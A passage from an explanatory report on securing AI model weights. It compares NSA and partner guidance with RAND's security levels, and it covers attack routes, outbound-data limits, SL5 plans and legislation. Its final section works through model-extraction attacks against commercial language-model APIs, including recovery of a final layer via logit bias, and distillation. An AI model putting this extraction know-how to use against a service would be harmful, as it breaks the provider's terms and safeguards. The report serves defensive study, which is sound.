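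The advice to treat imported weights as untrusted code matters most for file formats that can hold code as well as numbers, such as Python's pickle, which machine learning software has long used. The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of their layout.

In the 2023 guidelines, the agencies recommend scanning such files and opening them only in isolation. In the 2024 sheet, the NSA and its partners add that organisations should inspect a new model in a secure development zone, with AI-specific scanners "if and when available", before running it in their business environment. A scanner looks for code, so it will not find a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the weights. A valid signature won't reveal that behaviour either if the signer was careless or dishonest. The agencies also advise testing a model after any modification, which can reveal the behaviour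 only if the tests trigger it.

The 2024 sheet also gives the example of encrypting safetensors files "to protect their integrity and confidentiality", which could mislead. Encryption protects confidentiality, but it protects integrity only in an authenticated mode, which adds a check value for detecting changes to the data. Most modern systems use such a mode, but a deployer should confirm that theirs does.

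For recovery, the agencies recommend archiving each release in a "tamper-proof location" and, depending on what the system requires, using immutable backups, which nobody can change. In practice this usually means write-once storage, where files can't be altered or deleted until a set date, so an intruder with an administrator's password can't destroy the last good copy. The 2023 guidelines include offline backups, which give much the same protection by keeping the copy disconnected from the network.

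### Watching, cutting off and deleting

The NSA and its partners ask deployers to log a model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and to monitor for attempts to access or elicit data from it. Those logs would help deployers spot someone who sends thousands of strange queries, but would not necessarily show that an administrator had copied the weight file, because the copying happens in the storage system. To detect that kind of theft, a deployer also has to log reads of the file, which the agencies leave implicit.

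The agencies' closing list adds user and entity behaviour analytics, software that learns what is normal for each person and machine and raises an alarm when activity is unusual. If an engineer who usually reads a few hundred megabytes a day copies 140 gigabytes on a Sunday night, the access system would allow this because the engineer has permission, but the analytics should flag it. A thief is harder to detect if they copy the weights a little at a time from a server that regularly loads them, because that activity looks much more normal.

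In the same list, the agencies recommend ongoing checks for signs of compromise on every device used for privileged access. Elsewhere they advise hiring outside experts to audit the system and try to break into it before it goes live.

Deployers should be able to block a suspected user immediately and, in a major incident, disconnect all inbound connections. This locks out an attacker who is operating through the service from outside, but it does not by itself stop a program already inside from sending data out.

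The 2024 sheet uses unusually strict wording on deletion. It recommends "autonomous and irretrievable deletion" of components such as training models and cryptographic keys once a process that exposed them has finished. For example, a job that unpacks the weights into temporary storage should automatically delete that copy when it finishes, leaving nothing that can be recovered. The NSA and its partners extend this to whole drives in the 2025 data sheet. Before reusing or retiring a drive, the owner should overwrite it, erase its blocks, or use cryptographic erasure.

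Cryptographic erasure means destroying the key and leaving the encrypted data where it is. It takes a moment however large the file is, and it works on every copy encrypted with that key, including ones the owner has forgotten. It also works on solid-state drives, where overwriting a file can leave old fragments behind because the drive moves data around internally. The method fails if a copy of the key survives, or if somebody saved the weights unencrypted.

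Organisations sometimes have reason to keep a model's weights rather than delete them. The NCSC advises those that acted on a model's output to consider how long they may have to explain those actions, and whether they would need the weights to do it.

### What carries over from the 2025 data sheet

The 2025 data sheet from the NSA and its partners is about datasets, but model weights also need protection in storage, in transit and in use. An organisation that applies the sheet's advice to its weights gets more precise guidance than the 2024 sheet gives.

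The agencies call AES-256, encryption with a 256-bit key, the de facto industry standard and note that experts consider it resistant to quantum computers. For data in transit, they recommend TLS with AES-256 or post-quantum encryption. Post-quantum encryption matters most for weights that will stay sensitive for a long time, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later if a future quantum computer can break the method the two ends used to agree on a key. The weights of a general model may be obsolete in a few years, but weights adapted on a weapons programme's documents could stay sensitive for decades.

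The agencies also recommend quantum-resistant digital signatures for training datasets, and cite two federal standards for them, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205. They want whoever revises a dataset to sign the new version. A developer can sign checkpoints the same way, and the size of the file hardly matters because the developer can sign a short hash of it.

For storage, the agencies recommend devices that comply with FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. They say Security Level 3 of the previous version, FIPS 140-2, provides robust protection. At that level, a device must encrypt data and also resist physical tampering, for instance by wiping its keys when someone opens the case. But the agencies leave the choice of level to each organisation's risk assessment.

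The agencies mention several ways to protect data during computation. In the 2025 sheet, they recommend secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data, but warn that the computing power required may limit such techniques. In the 2023 guidelines, they mention homomorphic encryption, which is still too slow for routine use with large models. Secure enclaves, which are protected regions within a computer, are also recommended in the 2025 sheet and are probably the most practical choice for weights. (In the 2024 sheet, the agencies also use "enclave" for a highly restricted part of a network.) The enclave has to include the AI chip, because if it covers only the server's main processor, the weights leave it as soon as the model starts running.

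The agencies also say that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. Extending this recommendation to weights would mean that an organisation that adapts a model on restricted documents should treat the new weights as restricted, even if the original model was not.

### Following a 140-gigabyte file

Suppose a defence contractor licenses a model to run on its own servers. The model has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, so the file is 140 gigabytes. The steps below combine recommendations from the three documents, with the year of the relevant document in brackets. The example uses invented details where the agencies give none.

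1. Before delivery, the contractor asks the developer for a threat model and writes security requirements into the contract (2024).
2. The file arrives over a TLS connection (2024, 2025). It lands on an isolated machine in a secure development zone, away from the business network (2024).
3. The contractor computes the file's hash, which takes a few minutes, and checks it against the developer's signed value (2023). It scans the file for code (2023, 2024) and then tests the model inside the same zone. When the tests end, an automatic job deletes the unpacked copy (2024).
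4. The contractor encrypts the file with AES-256 (2025) and keeps the key under the protection of an HSM (2024). The encrypted file goes into a highly restricted zone (2024).
5. It makes a second encrypted copy for a tamper-proof archive, and stores the key and hash for that copy somewhere else (2024). It now holds 280 gigabytes of encrypted weights.
6. Five engineers have permission to read the file. Each logs in with a hardware security key from a dedicated workstation, and a second engineer must approve (2024).
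7. Three servers load the model. Each one proves its identity, gets the key through the HSM, and decrypts the weights into the memory of its AI chips. A chip with 192 gigabytes of memory can hold the whole model, and chips with 80 gigabytes would have to share it. There are now three unencrypted copies, 420 gigabytes in all. Secure enclaves protect them if the hardware supports it (2025), along with patched firmware and disabled ports (2024).
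8. Staff query the model through an interface that returns only text. The contractor logs the queries, watches for unusual behaviour and scans regularly for tampering (2024).
9. The contractor trains the model further on its own documents and saves eight checkpoints, which adds 1.12 terabytes. Each needs its own hash (2023), encryption and access rules, and the contractor now has the strongest reason of all to protect them, since they may reveal its documents.
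10. An alarm goes off. The contractor blocks the suspected account, cuts inbound connections and, if the hash of a running version no longer matches, reloads the archived one (2024).
11. The licence ends. The contractor decides whether it must keep an archived copy, destroys the keys for everything else, and wipes the drives before reusing them (2025). It also restarts the servers, so that no weights stay in memory.

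The contractor licensed one file, but by step 9 it is responsible for thirteen sets of weights, three of them in use and unencrypted. Most of the agencies' specific advice about weights concerns the stored copies. The main extra protection for the three in use is the enclave, which the contractor would find only in the 2025 sheet, under the heading of data.

### How firm the wording is

The firmest instructions in the 2024 sheet concern ordinary security. The NSA and its partners tell readers to "require" multifactor authentication and dedicated workstations for administrators, and to "ensure" that logins resist phishing. They use softer wording for most controls that would give weights more protection than other files. They offer the two-person rule as an example of how to fix blind spots in an organisation's defences, and recommend hardware protections "as feasible". They firmly tell readers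 to isolate weight storage, but list the vault, the zone and the HSM only as examples of how to do it, and these offer different levels of protection.

A deployer could therefore skip the two-person rule, decide that shielding wasn't feasible, put the weights in a password-protected storage service, and still claim to follow the sheet. I don't think the agencies want this, but the text doesn't make clear whether the claim would be valid.

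They also quantify almost nothing. They set no limit on how many people may have access or how many copies may exist, and no deadline for detecting a theft or cutting a connection. They don't specify how long to keep logs or how often to change keys. The 2025 sheet does have a few exact specifications that auditors can check, such as the 256-bit key.

Some of this vagueness is reasonable. The same sheet has to serve a bank with a small fraud model and a contractor with a large one adapted on military data, and a fixed limit of five people would not suit both. But the vagueness makes compliance harder to verify. A customer or licensor that wants the two-person rule has to write its own version into the contract, specifying the number of people, the time limit on each approval, and the machines it covers.

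### The link to CISA's Performance Goals

Many recommendations in the 2024 sheet end with a tag such as "CPG 2.L". These tags refer to the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, which CISA developed with NIST, the US standards institute. CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* page describes them as a voluntary baseline, meant to help small and medium-sized organisations start with a limited number of essential actions.

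The sheet doesn't give the goals' names, but they appear in the web links behind the tags. The goals for the controls most relevant to weights are listed below.

| Control in the 2024 sheet | Tag | Name of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits with the two-person rule | 2.E | Separating User and Privileged Accounts |
| Encryption at rest, isolated storage | 2.L | Secure Sensitive Data |
| Encryption in transit | 2.K | Strong and Agile Encryption |
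| Phishing-resistant login, administrator workstations | 2.H | Phishing-Resistant Multifactor Authentication |
| Boundary protections | 2.F | Network Segmentation |
| Network monitoring, model logs | 2.T | Log Collection |
| Immutable backups | 2.R | System Backups |
| Monitoring for abnormal behaviour | 3.A | Detecting Relevant Threats and TTPs (attackers' methods) |

The tagged goals often match the recommendations only loosely. Goal 2.E is about giving administrators a separate account for privileged work, so an organisation can meet it without having a two-person rule. Hardware protections, interface hardening, hashed archives and secure deletion have no tag. The tags show which familiar goal a recommendation is related to, but a company that has met every tagged goal may still lack the controls that matter most for weights.

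CISA first published the goals in October 2022. The following March, CISA (2023) "reorganized, reordered and renumbered" them to follow the functions of NIST's cybersecurity framework, which were then Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The tags in the 2024 sheet fit the new order, with 1 for Identify, 2 for Protect and 3 for Detect.

CISA revised the goals again in December 2025. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025) announced that they now follow the latest version of NIST's framework, and Cybersecurity Dive reported a new category called "Govern". NIST's framework puts Govern first, ahead of Identify. The revision also removed some goals and added others, according to the software company Tandem's guide, *Updated CISA Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)*. The old tags therefore very likely no longer match, and someone who looks up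 "2.L" in the current edition may find a different goal or none. Searching by name is safer, starting with "Secure Sensitive Data", as is checking that the goal still exists.

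## The case for stronger protection of frontier weights

The agencies let each organisation decide how much security its weights need. That works for most files, but critics think it fails for frontier models, because foreign intelligence services want the weights and have methods that ordinary security doesn't stop. The argument comes mainly from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which examines how a developer could protect its weights from attackers ranging from hobbyists to the most capable states. Nevo and five co-authors drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six information security specialists from government.

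The agencies seem to have known RAND's work, because the remark about costly prerequisites in their 2024 deployment sheet closely follows RAND's wording. RAND finished its report after the sheet came out, so the agencies probably drew on the 2023 interim version. The sheet repeats RAND's reason for guarding weights but does not rank attackers by capability.

### Thirty-eight attack routes

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could get at model weights. Many are routine, such as exploiting unpatched software or stealing a password. Others are rarer, such as tapping cables, tampering with equipment before delivery, blackmailing an employee, getting a spy hired, or breaking in with weapons. RAND looked for real cases of each. If it found no public case, it kept the route only if several experts vouched for secret cases or most of the experts who commented thought it likely to appear.

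It then sorted attackers into five classes and asked experts how likely each class was to succeed with each route against an average technology company with basic security. The estimated chance of getting a spy hired is at most 20 percent for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal syndicates. It is 40 to 60 percent for a standard operation by a leading state agency, and over 80 percent for one of the few operations a top state prioritizes. Success here means getting closer to the weights, and the thief may still need other attacks to steal them.

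These figures are rounded expert opinions. Most of the experts scored only a minority of the routes, and they disagreed much more about state attackers than about weaker ones. Even a low score is not very reassuring, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five works is about 67 percent. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a failed one may alert the defender.

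Eight of the routes are probably feasible for states but out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker. A company that plans only for criminals could leave all eight open without knowing it. Strong defenses elsewhere would not make up for that, because even excellent software security does not protect against a bribed administrator.

RAND also warns against judging safety by what an attack costs. Suppose it costs $500,000 to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the vendor. A state with a stock of zero-days can use the same one against several targets, so stealing from one more company costs it far less.

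### The five security levels

RAND defines a security level for each class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encrypted weights, access logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, an outside security review |
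| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct read access even for authorised staff, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outbound data, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network or a sealed device for the weights, eight layers |

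A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed. The number of independent layers doubles at each step from SL3 because a state may have enough zero-days to get through several layers at once.

The higher levels are expensive. At SL4, RAND expects a company to have a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-level hackers, and to put preventing leaks ahead of speed and convenience.

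RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. For models in everyday use, it wants something like an HSM that holds the weights and also runs the model, so that the weights never come out. It knew of no such device. (It also asks for a casing that meets level 6 of FIPS 140-3, a standard with only four levels.)

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says the levels are not a standard, and the lists for SL4 and SL5 are best read as informed guesses.

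The case for having security levels at all is stronger than the case for any particular list. When security guidance doesn't set a goal, one developer can follow it by preparing for criminals and another by preparing for a foreign state. RAND accepts this flexibility when the company would bear most of the losses from a theft, but objects when a theft could harm the public, because outsiders then need to know which attackers the company is prepared for.

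### The deployment sheet and RAND's levels compared

| Measure | 2024 deployment sheet | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The organisation's own risk tolerance and threat profile | A named class of attacker for each level |
| Access | Privileged users under a two-person rule | SL3: approval by several people, and at most 20 people able to copy the weights |
| Login | Phishing-resistant | SL2: hardware keys |
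| Encryption of stored weights | Yes, with keys in an HSM | SL1: 128-bit; SL2: 256-bit, with a key management system |
| Isolation | A vault, a restricted zone or an HSM | SL4: physically separate; SL5: cut off from outside networks, or in a sealed device |
| Copies | Version control and a protected archive | SL2: monitoring of copies; SL3: a few central locations |
| Outbound data | Firewall lists of permitted connections, but no limit on volume | SL3: a limit on some interfaces; SL4: a hardware limit on all of them |
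| Staff | Training and management of logins | SL3: background checks; SL4: closer monitoring |
| Outside testing | Audits and attempted break-ins before launch | SL3: an elite team with staff logins; SL4: a team with experience of foreign intelligence services |

The two agree on much of the basic approach, and some of the sheet's measures are strong. Phishing-resistant login belongs to SL2, the two-person rule is close to SL3, and protection against radio leaks and unneeded hardware connections first appears at SL4. But the NSA and its partners chose measures from several levels without completing any of the higher ones. For example, a deployer could follow the sheet and shield its storage room against radio leaks, but hire the room's administrator without a background check.

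Another gap is that the agencies don't ask for a central record of every copy of the weights in the deployment sheet, although in the 2023 guidelines they expect organisations to know where their AI assets are. At RAND's SL2, companies search their networks for stray copies. At SL3, staff can no longer make copies on their own, and each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. In *Security*, a 2025 talk about data centres and model weights, the speaker said weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which would fail SL2.

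The sheet doesn't include personnel vetting either. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. At SL4, it recommends that those with access go through a programme comparable to the one for Americans who handle nuclear weapons. The two-person rule would hinder a single spy on the staff, but two spies could approve each other's requests.

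The agencies recommend an outside penetration test, but a week's work by a small consultancy could meet that recommendation. A customer could learn little from a pass about how well the system would withstand an attack by a state. At RAND's SL3, testers get the source code, employee logins and substantial funding. At SL4, the company also checks that the isolation still works by running software beside the weights that repeatedly tries to copy itself out.

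### Slowing down a 140-gigabyte file

A limit on outbound data is probably the measure most specific to weights. Passwords and customer records are small, so slowing a connection barely protects them. Weights are far larger than the text a model produces, so a defender can set a limit that lets the text through but makes the weights very slow to steal.

Copying out the 140-gigabyte file from the earlier example takes about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second and about 31 hours at ten megabits per second.

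The slower connection gives the defender time to notice the theft and cut it off. Few security teams could investigate an alarm and act on it within 19 minutes, but 31 hours is enough if somebody is on duty. If nobody works weekends, a thief who starts at six on Friday evening can finish at about one on Sunday morning, before staff return.

A limit of ten megabits per second would be little burden for a deployer that serves only text. It allows more than a million characters every second, far more than a few hundred employees could read. The limit would get in the way if the model produced video, or if the deployer sent large logs or backups over the same connection.

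But thieves may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models often still work well when each weight is rounded to four bits, which would shrink this file from 140 gigabytes to 35. It also warns that some models consist of partly separate networks, called experts, so stealing a quarter of the weights might still give the thief dangerous abilities. The table applies both reductions. Its last row uses RAND's example limit for SL4 of 5 percent of the weights' size per year.

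| Outbound limit | Full file (140 GB) | Four-bit version (35 GB) | A quarter of that (8.75 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| 10 megabits per second | 31 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 5 percent of the file per year | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth the size of the file, and to set the limit accordingly.

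The ten-megabit limit works only when combined with detection. Over a year, a connection at that limit could carry about 39 terabytes, or 280 copies of the file, so a thief who copies slowly enough to escape notice still gets the weights.

The annual limit can work even if nobody notices the thief, but it makes normal use difficult. For this file, it allows about 220 characters per second, roughly enough for one chatbot answer at a time. For a two-terabyte model, it allows about 3,200, still far too few for a public service. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others found them ineffective and very disruptive.

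Any limit also fails if the thief can go around it. An employee might carry the weights out on a drive, or an intruder might find another copy on a server with a faster connection. If software enforces the limit, an intruder with enough control can switch it off, so RAND wants hardware to enforce it at SL4. The limit also has to apply to all connections combined, or a thief can use several at once.

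RAND's SL5 limit on outbound data is too high for small models. It allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network. At that rate, the 140-gigabyte file could leave in less than three months, and the four-bit version in about three weeks, although several people would also have to approve each transfer. RAND had models of a terabyte or more in mind, so a deployer with a smaller one should not copy the limit.

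### Work on SL5 since 2024

The security levels soon became the basis for more detailed plans. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national effort to reach the top level. He argued that AI systems face both skilled state hackers and weaker attackers who will become more capable with AI.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to work out what that level requires in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI company decision-makers, data centre operators and chip providers among the participants. The group wants frontier developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

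*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, published in March. It plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and infrastructure built over decades. It concentrates on measures with long lead times, such as buildings and chips. If it is right about those lead times, a developer that waits for clear evidence of state attacks before it starts building will be years late.

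Their design puts the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. This network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building and running only approved code. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. Staff carry anything larger, such as a full set of weights, on encrypted drives. The authors acknowledge that this could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

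A company can't serve the public from such a network, but Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer that uses its models for AI research inside the company. They expect such models to be worth more for that work than as a product.

Some of the protections the paper calls for can't be bought today. It says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to keep memory isolated, and that chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Changing that takes years of work with the manufacturers. Other protections, such as the strongest class of NSA-certified network encryption, are available only through governments. The paper also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

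For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI ranked first for importance, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Secure enclaves ranked fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Specifications for top-tier security testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

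That last result needs some caution because three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such testing. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Nevo led the 2024 report and is a senior author of the 2026 agenda, and Lahav of Irregular is an author of both, so agreement between the two works is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

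RAND has since extended its method from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 attack routes and proposes five levels of protection. This knowledge is harder to contain than a file because an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

### Congress and the security playbook

Members of Congress wanted the NSA to write the more specific guidance itself. Representative LaHood introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* in the House on 11 June 2025. The bill would direct the NSA's AI Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" on defending advanced AI from theft. According to MeriTalk, the sponsors came from both parties and included the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on China.

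The bill is closer to RAND's approach than the deployment sheet is. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, the playbook would address states and other well-resourced attackers, and identify the parts of a model whose theft would help an adversary most. The NSA would interview developers and visit their facilities, and part of the playbook would be unclassified so that private companies could use it.

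Senators Young and Kelly introduced a companion bill in November 2025. SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook* reported that the playbook was expected to cover weight theft and insider threats. Neither bill had become law when the legislation tracker AGORA last collected them, in January 2026 (*Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, 2025) and February 2026 (*S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, 2025). Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

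The idea became law by another route. The House put the playbook into its annual intelligence bill, as ModernAction describes, and Congress then folded an intelligence act into the defence act for 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) dates the enactment to 18 December 2025. The title no longer mentions a playbook, but the duty is similar. The NSA's director must develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by states, work with outside organisations on it, and keep it up to date.

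The NSA can publish this guidance in classified or unclassified form. It is unclear whether the agency has finished any of it. If the most useful parts are classified, developers with cleared staff may already have them while other companies and the public do not.

### The agencies' side of the argument

A good reply to much of this criticism is that the NSA and its partners wrote the deployment sheet for organisations that run somebody else's model, whereas RAND wrote for the companies that build the most capable ones. A hospital or a small defence supplier can't hire 100 security specialists, and most readers would probably ignore the sheet if it required that. The agencies also tell readers to adapt the measures to the threats they face, so a deployer that expects a foreign state to attack should do more than one that doesn't.

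The reply is weaker when a deployer holds a frontier model. A copy stolen from the deployer is as useful to a thief as one stolen from the developer, so it needs the same protection. RAND's security levels also cover models that run on a customer's premises, and at SL4 no third party would have access to the weights. That would rule out the arrangement the agencies wrote the sheet for, at least until someone builds a sealed device that can run the model without revealing its weights. Advice to adapt also doesn't help a deployer that can't know whether a foreign state is interested in it.

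The agencies may also be giving frontier developers more specific help in private. Detailed public advice could help attackers, and intelligence about a particular spy service is usually classified. RAND tells companies at SL4 to keep important details of their weight security secret.

The most direct evidence for such help is a statement the NSA made on 8 December 2026, reported by Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The agency said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting [AI companies'] models, research, and people" and that it was working with the companies to defend against this threat.

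The NSA had another reason to describe the relationship as helpful. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, says the statement appeared to respond to reports that the agency was weighing sweeping restrictions on cryptography research. AI companies had reportedly paused such research under NSA pressure. The agency denied that it was slowing technology down, but DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

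The published quotations don't name the companies or describe the help. The NSA might be sending warnings about particular hackers, testing defences or vetting staff, or it might only be holding meetings. Earlier, in August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency had a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, but the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Testing what a model can do is also different from protecting its weights.

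Other evidence suggests that private help was still incomplete in 2026. In March, Thiergart and colleagues asked whether developers would need the government's help to vet staff. In July, Gekker and colleagues still listed sharing classified threat intelligence with developers as something to build. Some sharing may have existed by then, but people working on the problem evidently didn't think it was enough.

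It is therefore reasonable to believe that the NSA gives some American developers private help, but no public evidence shows whether that help brings any of them to SL4. The statement also concerns American AI companies, so a Canadian or Australian contractor with a licensed frontier model on its own servers would have to rely on its own government or the developer for anything beyond the public sheet.

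## The case that guarding weight files is not enough

Two groups doubt that protecting weight files achieves much. American AI companies worry that outsiders can copy a model's abilities through its public interface without touching the weights, and the NSA now shares that worry. The companies want the interface protected as well. Supporters of open models expect somebody to publish the weights of a similarly capable model within months anyway. They think secrecy causes only a short delay and denies the public the benefits of openness in the meantime.

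### Copying a small model exactly

Model extraction means reconstructing a model from its answers. The 2023 guidelines cite an early demonstration, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). An API is the interface through which other programs send queries to a model.

Their easiest target was logistic regression, a simple method that turns a few facts into a probability. An invented example is a model that estimates the probability that a customer will repay a loan from two yes-or-no facts. It has three secret numbers: a starting score and a weight for each fact. The model adds the starting score and the weights of the facts that apply to get a score *s*, then converts *s* into a probability with a public formula, 1/(1 + e^−s). Anyone can reverse that formula to get the score from the probability. If the model gives 50 percent for a customer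 with neither fact, 73 percent with only the first and 88 percent with only the second, the scores are 0, 1 and 2. The starting score is therefore 0 and the weights are 1 and 2, so three queries reveal the whole model. A model with 100 facts would take 101 queries.

Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on two commercial services and then attacked them. They copied a logistic regression on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no branches, can't be copied by solving equations, so they traced the branches one at a time. The largest tree they report took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Both copies matched the originals on every input they tested.

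The researchers could still copy models that returned only the decision and withheld the probability, which is the obvious defence. The copies agreed with the original on more than 99 percent of inputs, though they took up to 100 times as many queries to build.

A copied model can be useful to an attacker even if it isn't valuable in itself. Someone who copies a bank's fraud filter can test transactions against the copy until one gets through, without the bank seeing any of the failed attempts.

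### What the last layer gives away

These methods don't scale to large language models, which are far bigger and contain parts that the equations can't handle. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues got further in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) by starting with the model's final layer.

At each step, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, whose length is called the model's hidden width. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights to produce a much longer list of scores, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. In the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA, the hidden width is 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The model therefore computes 32,000 scores from only 8,192 numbers, and the attack exploits that redundancy.

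A toy model shows how. It has four tokens and a hidden width of two. The attacker sees only the three columns of scores.

| Token | Secret final-layer weights | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2, 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 1, 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |

(The secret short lists behind the three prompts are 2, 1 and 1, 0 and 3, 2. For token D and the first prompt, the model computes 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5.)

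The third column is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because the model computes each column from only two numbers. The scores are Q = W × H, where W holds the final layer's weights and H the short lists, so the rank of Q can't exceed the hidden width. An attacker can find that width by sending prompts until new answers are only mixtures of earlier ones.

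The first two columns of scores also equal the final layer's secret weights multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. The multiplication preserves relations between tokens, so in both versions row C is the sum of rows A and B, and row D is twice A minus B. Mathematicians call this recovering the layer "up to a linear transformation". No attacker can work out the matrix by asking more questions, because a model with the multiplied weights as its final layer and suitably adjusted earlier layers would give exactly the same answers.

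Real models round their numbers, so the columns never match perfectly. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much each additional direction contributes, and looked for the point where the contributions drop sharply. They checked the method on six models with public weights. In five cases, the result was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

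Commercial services did not show customers all the scores. But OpenAI's service returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens of their choice. An attacker could raise the scores of a few obscure tokens enough for them to appear among those returned, read their values, subtract the amount added, and repeat until they had every token's score.

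| Target | What the researchers recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ada and babbage | The final layer, up to a linear transformation | Under $20 |
| OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo | The hidden width only | Under $200 |
| OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo | The final layer (estimated, not carried out) | Under $2,000 |

The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, so these prices are out of date, as are the models. The result still matters because it disproved the assumption that nobody could extract any exact weights from a commercial language model by querying it.

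An attacker who recovers only a model's final layer cannot run the model. In the LLaMA model above, that layer has about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4 percent. The width does give a competitor a hint about the model's total size, which companies often keep secret. Developers now complain about a different kind of copying, which captures a model's abilities without recovering any of its weights.

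### Inversion and extraction

The 2024 deployment sheet from the NSA and its partners tells deployers, under the heading "Protect model weights", to return minimal data from their interfaces "to inhibit model inversion". A footnote in their 2025 data sheet defines model inversion as analysing a system's outputs to uncover details of its training data. By that definition, the 2024 control protects training data, such as medical records or company documents, and has no particular connection to weights.

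Extraction fits the heading. The agencies say their purpose there is to increase the effort an adversary needs to get the weights out, and an attacker who solves for a model's parameters is getting weights out through the query interface. Inferring that a certain patient was in the training data doesn't fit, because it doesn't get any weights out.

The confusion is understandable, since extraction and inversion both exploit detailed answers. Extraction can also be a first step toward inversion because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, many inversion attacks work better when the attacker holds the model. Returning less detail hinders both. But a deployer that reads the sheet literally could decide that its model learned only from public text, has no secrets to invert, and can safely return full probabilities. That would leave the model exposed to extraction, the attack the recommendation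 belongs with.

Other lines in the 2024 sheet fit extraction better, although none mentions weights. The agencies advise deployers to watch for attempts to "aggregate inference responses", high-frequency or repetitive inputs, and "oracle-style" attacks, in which an attacker learns from the model's replies.

### Learning from the answers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish between attackers who want a *high-fidelity* copy, which gives the same answer as the original to every input, and those who want an *accurate* copy, which only has to perform about as well on some set of tasks. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is meant to produce an accurate copy.

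Suppose a company wants to make its model better at programming. It sends a stronger model many programming problems, collects the answers and as much of the reasoning as it can get, discards the answers that don't work, and trains its model to make the remaining ones more likely. Developers routinely do this with their own models to produce small, cheap versions. The dispute is about doing it with a competitor's model in violation of the terms of use.

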